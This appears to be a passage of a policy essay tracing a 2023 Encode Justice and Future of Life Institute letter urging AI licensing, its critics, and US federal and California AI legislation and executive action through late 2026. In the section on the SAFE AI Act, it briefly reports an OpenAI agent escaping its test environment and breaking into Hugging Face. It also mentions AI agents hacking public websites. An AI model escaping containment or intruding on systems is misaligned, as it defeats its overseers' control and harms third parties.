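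There is a good reason not to leave hiring entirely to the second decision. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that if many employers rely on the same model, an applicant it rates badly may be rejected everywhere. They use this as an argument against licensing, which they expect to leave fewer models on the market. But it is also a reason for an authority to check models likely to be widely used for hiring bias before release, even though it is difficult to choose a measure of fairness.

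Myers West doubts that a licence would do much, even with sensible conditions. Commenting on proposals made at a Senate hearing, she feared "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies could point to their licence and avoid real liability when their systems went wrong. Her objection applies more strongly to the letter than to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, because only the senators proposed a right to sue AI companies. Congress could address much of her concern by specifying that a licence is no defence in court. An applicant who was treated unfairly because of the model could then seek compensation, which a licensing decision alone would not give her.

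From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences were meant to promote fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. The industry got these expectations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He also describes "pirate" radio stations, including one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and expects freely available AI models to make it just as easy to operate AI without a licence.

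Wheeler concludes that licensing alone is not enough. He wants standards for the effects of all AI, whether or not the model is licensed, and a new federal agency to enforce them. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on radio emissions, whatever its design. He was responding to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had proposed licensing only projects above a certain scale. Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because it also included standards and an agency. Encode Justice and FLI also wanted to license high-risk narrow AI, so they were closer to Wheeler than Altman was. A small, freely available model used for fraud could still fall outside their scheme.

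### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing would fail even at its own aim, because malicious developers can ignore it. Governments could require data centres to report customers who use a lot of computing power, but that only works while dangerous models are expensive to train. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, needed 384 specialised chips for 60 days. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, that costs $0.8 million to $2.3 million, and they put the true figure below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. As costs fall, the government would have to watch more people, so they think licensing would delay the danger by "a few years" at most.

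They also expect it to strengthen the largest companies. Only a few firms would be able to build the best models, a flaw in one model would affect thousands of products, and those firms would influence what people can say to chatbots and hear from them.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, took the worry about power further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, any more than a pen or a computer, so a regulator that demands safety will push companies to keep the full model to themselves and give the public a restricted version. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those with full access will have an enormous advantage, and outsiders will try to steal the model or train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. A licensing board could become "the most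 powerful group in the world". He would regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that more people can find and counter threats.

Both essays predate the joint letter and are mainly about permission to develop models. Encode Justice and FLI asked for controls on deployment, which are easier to enforce against ordinary businesses. A company that sells a chatbot or a hiring tool to Americans has customers and bank accounts, and cannot easily hide what it is selling. An anonymous group training a model for an attack would not apply for a deployment licence. The enforcement objection therefore weakens the letter's case on deliberate catastrophic misuse more than its case on present harms.

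Howard agrees with the letter in supporting rules for high-risk applications. But his alternative relies on the threat of a lawsuit afterwards, which would do little to deter someone who wants to cause mass casualties. He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is harder to defend now that AI agents act with little supervision, sometimes inside the companies that develop them.

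Defenders of licensing answer the concern about concentration partly by proposing thresholds that spare small developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a licence limited to the models that require the most computation is "perhaps" more feasible, and such a licence would mostly affect companies that are already very large. But these thresholds would not help a start-up selling CV-screening software, which the letter would cover because of what the product is for. The part of the licence aimed at present harms could therefore burden small firms more than the part aimed at catastrophic risks.

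The senators' conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff would reduce the risk that officials favour a future employer. They would do less to address the problem Wheeler saw at the FCC, where licences made their holders rich enough to influence policy. The letter calls for more public participation to counter that kind of influence but proposes no mechanism.

Since 2023, training a leading model has become more expensive, while matching an older one has become cheaper. Training a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can do it and a regulator can probably find them. But smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A $100 million model would cost $1 million to reproduce after about eight and a half years if the cost of a given capability fell only as fast as it did for image classifiers,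 or after two years if it fell tenfold a year.

This matters for the letter's plan to apply the strictest scrutiny to "the most capable models". The models in that category change as the technology improves, so the number of companies in it should stay small enough to supervise. But a model that could help with weapons would remain just as dangerous after newer ones had overtaken it, and by then many more people could afford to build one like it. A threshold fixed at the dangerous capability would keep such models covered, but it would bring in more developers every year. Companies also now get more of their improvements from techniques applied after initial training, so the computation used in that training has become a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

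Governments have more power over the large developers than the objection implies. The US government already controls some model releases through what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on frontier development. But neither release controls nor audits do much about a capable model whose weights are already public.

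Kapoor and Narayanan meant the phrase "a few years" as a criticism, but a delay could be valuable if people used it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they are referring to slowing change in general. Because they still expect highly capable models to be widely available, they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. On that view, a licence could be worth having for the time it gains, provided that Congress also pays for the defences.

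## Reception and later policy

The letter seems to have gone almost unnoticed outside the two organisations that wrote it. The Future of Life Institute promoted it in its monthly newsletter, which had more than 41,000 subscribers, and Encode listed it on its website under "Featured Work". Carpenter and Ezell cited it as an example of a proposal for FDA-style licensing. No known press report covered the letter, and none of the eight addressees appears to have answered it publicly.

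This doesn't prove that the letter had no effect. Campaigners often write open letters partly to have something to give congressional staff, and meetings with staff rarely leave a public trace. But anyone who wants to credit the letter with later policy has to work mostly from resemblances. These can mislead, because Blumenthal, Hawley and OpenAI's Altman had all proposed licensing before October 2023. The evidence comes in three grades:

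- **Documented link:** a record connects a policy to the letter, or shows that Encode or FLI worked on the policy.
- **Shared provision:** a policy contains something the letter asked for, but no record connects the two.
- **Contrary outcome:** policymakers could have adopted something the letter asked for and did otherwise.

One law can earn more than one grade, since its provisions may have different histories.

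### Biden's order and the Senate roadmap

President Biden signed his executive order on AI five days after the letter came out. Officials must have drafted nearly all of it by then, so the letter can hardly have shaped it. Like the letter, the order covered both present harms and catastrophic risks, but it did not create a licence. Its firmest rules were about reporting. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results, and the Commerce Department was to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

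Some opponents of regulation expected the order to lead to licensing anyway. Reason's *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who warned that agencies could turn voluntary guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime".

The same article presented a remark Schumer made at an Insight Forum in November 2023 as a hopeful sign. He said that a "duty of care" had worked in other areas and seemed to fit AI "decently well". Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it can release its product without prior approval, and courts decide afterwards whether it was careful enough. Schumer's quoted words don't mention licences, though, and a law could include both licensing and a duty of care. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline had combined licensing with a right to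 sue.

The U.S. Senate's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) is a better guide to Schumer's position. He published it in May 2024 with Rounds, Heinrich and Young, and all four senators were among the letter's eight addressees. Contrary to the letter's main proposal, the roadmap proposed no licensing regime. It asked committees for a framework that, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate group's roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024), "specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". This left open compulsory testing, which is much weaker than a requirement to pass the tests.

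Young may have considered going further. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* cites a Politico report that he and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, were planning a bill to license the deployment of "advanced" models. In April 2024 the two introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, but it relied on voluntary standards. Either they dropped the licensing idea during drafting or Politico had heard about a separate bill that never appeared.

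In a letter on 21 November 2024, Encode Justice, FLI and nine other groups asked congressional leaders to pass the milder bill, the CREATE AI Act and a bill on the government's own use of AI before the session ended. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, also signed the letter and hosts it on its website. The groups warned of bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents", but none of the bills would have stopped a company from releasing anything. The groups probably chose these bills more because time was short than because their views had changed. Six weeks remained in the session, and they backed only bills that committees had already approved. Congress passed none of them.

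### California and the call for a ban

Encode had more success in California, where it co-sponsored two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, meaning that it helped develop and promote them. The bills have no documented link to the letter itself.

The first, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire independent auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval.

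Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it would regulate the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, but not smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The licensing letter would have met part of this objection, because its scope included high-risk uses of narrow AI. After the veto, Sunny Gandhi of Encode spoke of "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street".

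Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits. Encode helped to bring about the law, but it includes neither the licence nor the independent evaluation that Encode had asked Congress for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

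FLI still supported graduated rules in February 2025, when it published another tiered proposal, but that autumn it focused its publicity on a ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025) reported on the statement's celebrity backers in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. FLI counts 134,015 signatures.

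The ban is less of a break with licensing than it seems, since Tegmark had already told the Senate in 2023 that nobody should get a licence to develop uncontrollable AI. But it changes who decides. A company applying for a licence can present its evidence and get an answer, whereas under the ban it would have to wait until scientists in general and the public were persuaded, and no official would be responsible for deciding when that had happened.

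The two organisations signed another letter to the Senate together on 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories want the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine advanced models, and states to remain free to go further. They do not call for licensing or mention the burden of proof, bias or job losses, but they list child safety in chatbots among several other measures that deserve attention.

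The signatories call these demands a minimum. The demands had to be acceptable to a coalition ranging from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, so readers can't tell from the letter what Encode or FLI wants most. Still, the two groups refused in 2023 to put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms, and this time they signed a letter almost entirely about catastrophic risks.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's second attempt

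Hawley and Blumenthal had also moved away from licensing. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers systems that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying such a system, or face a fine of $1 million a day.

The bill is stricter than the reporting in Biden's order, but it does not create a licence of the kind the letter describes. The company must hand over information and submit to testing, but the bill sets no safety standard that the system must meet before release. It also leaves out the high-risk narrow systems, such as facial recognition, that the senators had included in their 2023 outline. The bill follows the letter in requiring testing by someone other than the developer, but departs from it in its narrower scope and its lack of a release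 test.

A year later, the senators were still asking for a vote on their bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on a letter in which they told congressional leaders that swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for their bill or for rival proposals, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". The bill appears to have had no vote since.

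### Government control of releases in 2026

By then the administration was already controlling releases without a new law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to the most capable models. A clause in the order prevents officials from reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tegmark, whose organisation had sought such a requirement for years, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

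Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. It said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

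In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. His think tank is progressive and sharply critical of Trump, but OpenAI's own announcement supports his central point. A company that waits for the government's agreement before a launch, two weeks after a competitor lost its products, is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

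In practice, the later policy therefore requires permission before release, as the 2023 letter also proposed. It differs in most other respects from what Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted, and nothing connects it to their letter. Conner traces the policy to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities.

"AI Licensing for a Better Future" asked Congress to create the licensing regime, but the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress. The letter also called for the public, academics and civil society to be at the centre of policymaking. The administration finished its framework in August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders cannot know what a developer has to prove. The framework applies only to frontier models, which leaves out hiring software and other high-risk narrow AI.

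Independent evaluation is the only one of the letter's conditions on which there has been some progress. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Whether these auditors are independent enough to meet the letter's condition depends on who chooses and pays them.

Conner worries most that a president could use such power against opponents or to help friends. He imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. He also points to Trump's order against "woke AI" and thinks officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. He wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps reserve the right to overrule the president.

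The 2023 letter contains none of these safeguards. An act of Congress would at least have given companies a published rule to rely on. But a regulator deciding whether a model was "ethical" and "fair" could refuse it a license for political reasons and still claim to be applying the test. Encode Justice and FLI worried that industry would have too much influence over the regulator, and gave less thought to how a government might use the power to refuse licenses.

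### The bills of late 2026

Jay Obernolte, another of the letter's addressees, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The letter also proposed tiers and audits, but its tiers depended on how capable and risky a model is. Obernolte also wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since produced a revised version of the bill without him.

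Don Beyer, who had also received the letter, has become one of the most active members of the House on AI safety. He co-chairs the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). That day, he, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a full draft followed on 2 December. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December.

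*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Trahan |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block dangerous models |
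| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the letter's main proposal because it would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach is a much more likely model for the bill than a three-year-old letter.

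The SAFE AI Act doesn't require a licence, but in some ways it is more ambitious than the letter. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, whereas the letter focused on deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which the letter didn't address.

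Beyer, who received the letter, gives other reasons for supporting the legislation. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), he cites recent AI incidents and warnings from experts. In one such incident in July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Maloy argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, which is similar to the letter's burden of proof. Without evidence that any of the sponsors used the letter, such similarities can't be attributed to its influence.

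All three bills concern advanced general-purpose models, so none of them takes up the letter's plan to license high-risk narrow AI. For example, they would probably not cover an employer's CV-screening program.

It is unclear whether Encode or FLI has endorsed any of the three. Jacobs's announcement of the SAFE AI outline names no supporting organisations. The revised FRONTIER Act would fall short of the minimum that both groups set out in September because it lacks binding federal standards, while the SAFE AI Act would meet their demands on standards, outside testing and state law.

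None of the bills is likely to pass soon. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. That act's emergency powers would apply almost at once, but companies would have 18 months to meet most of its other requirements, which means until September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.
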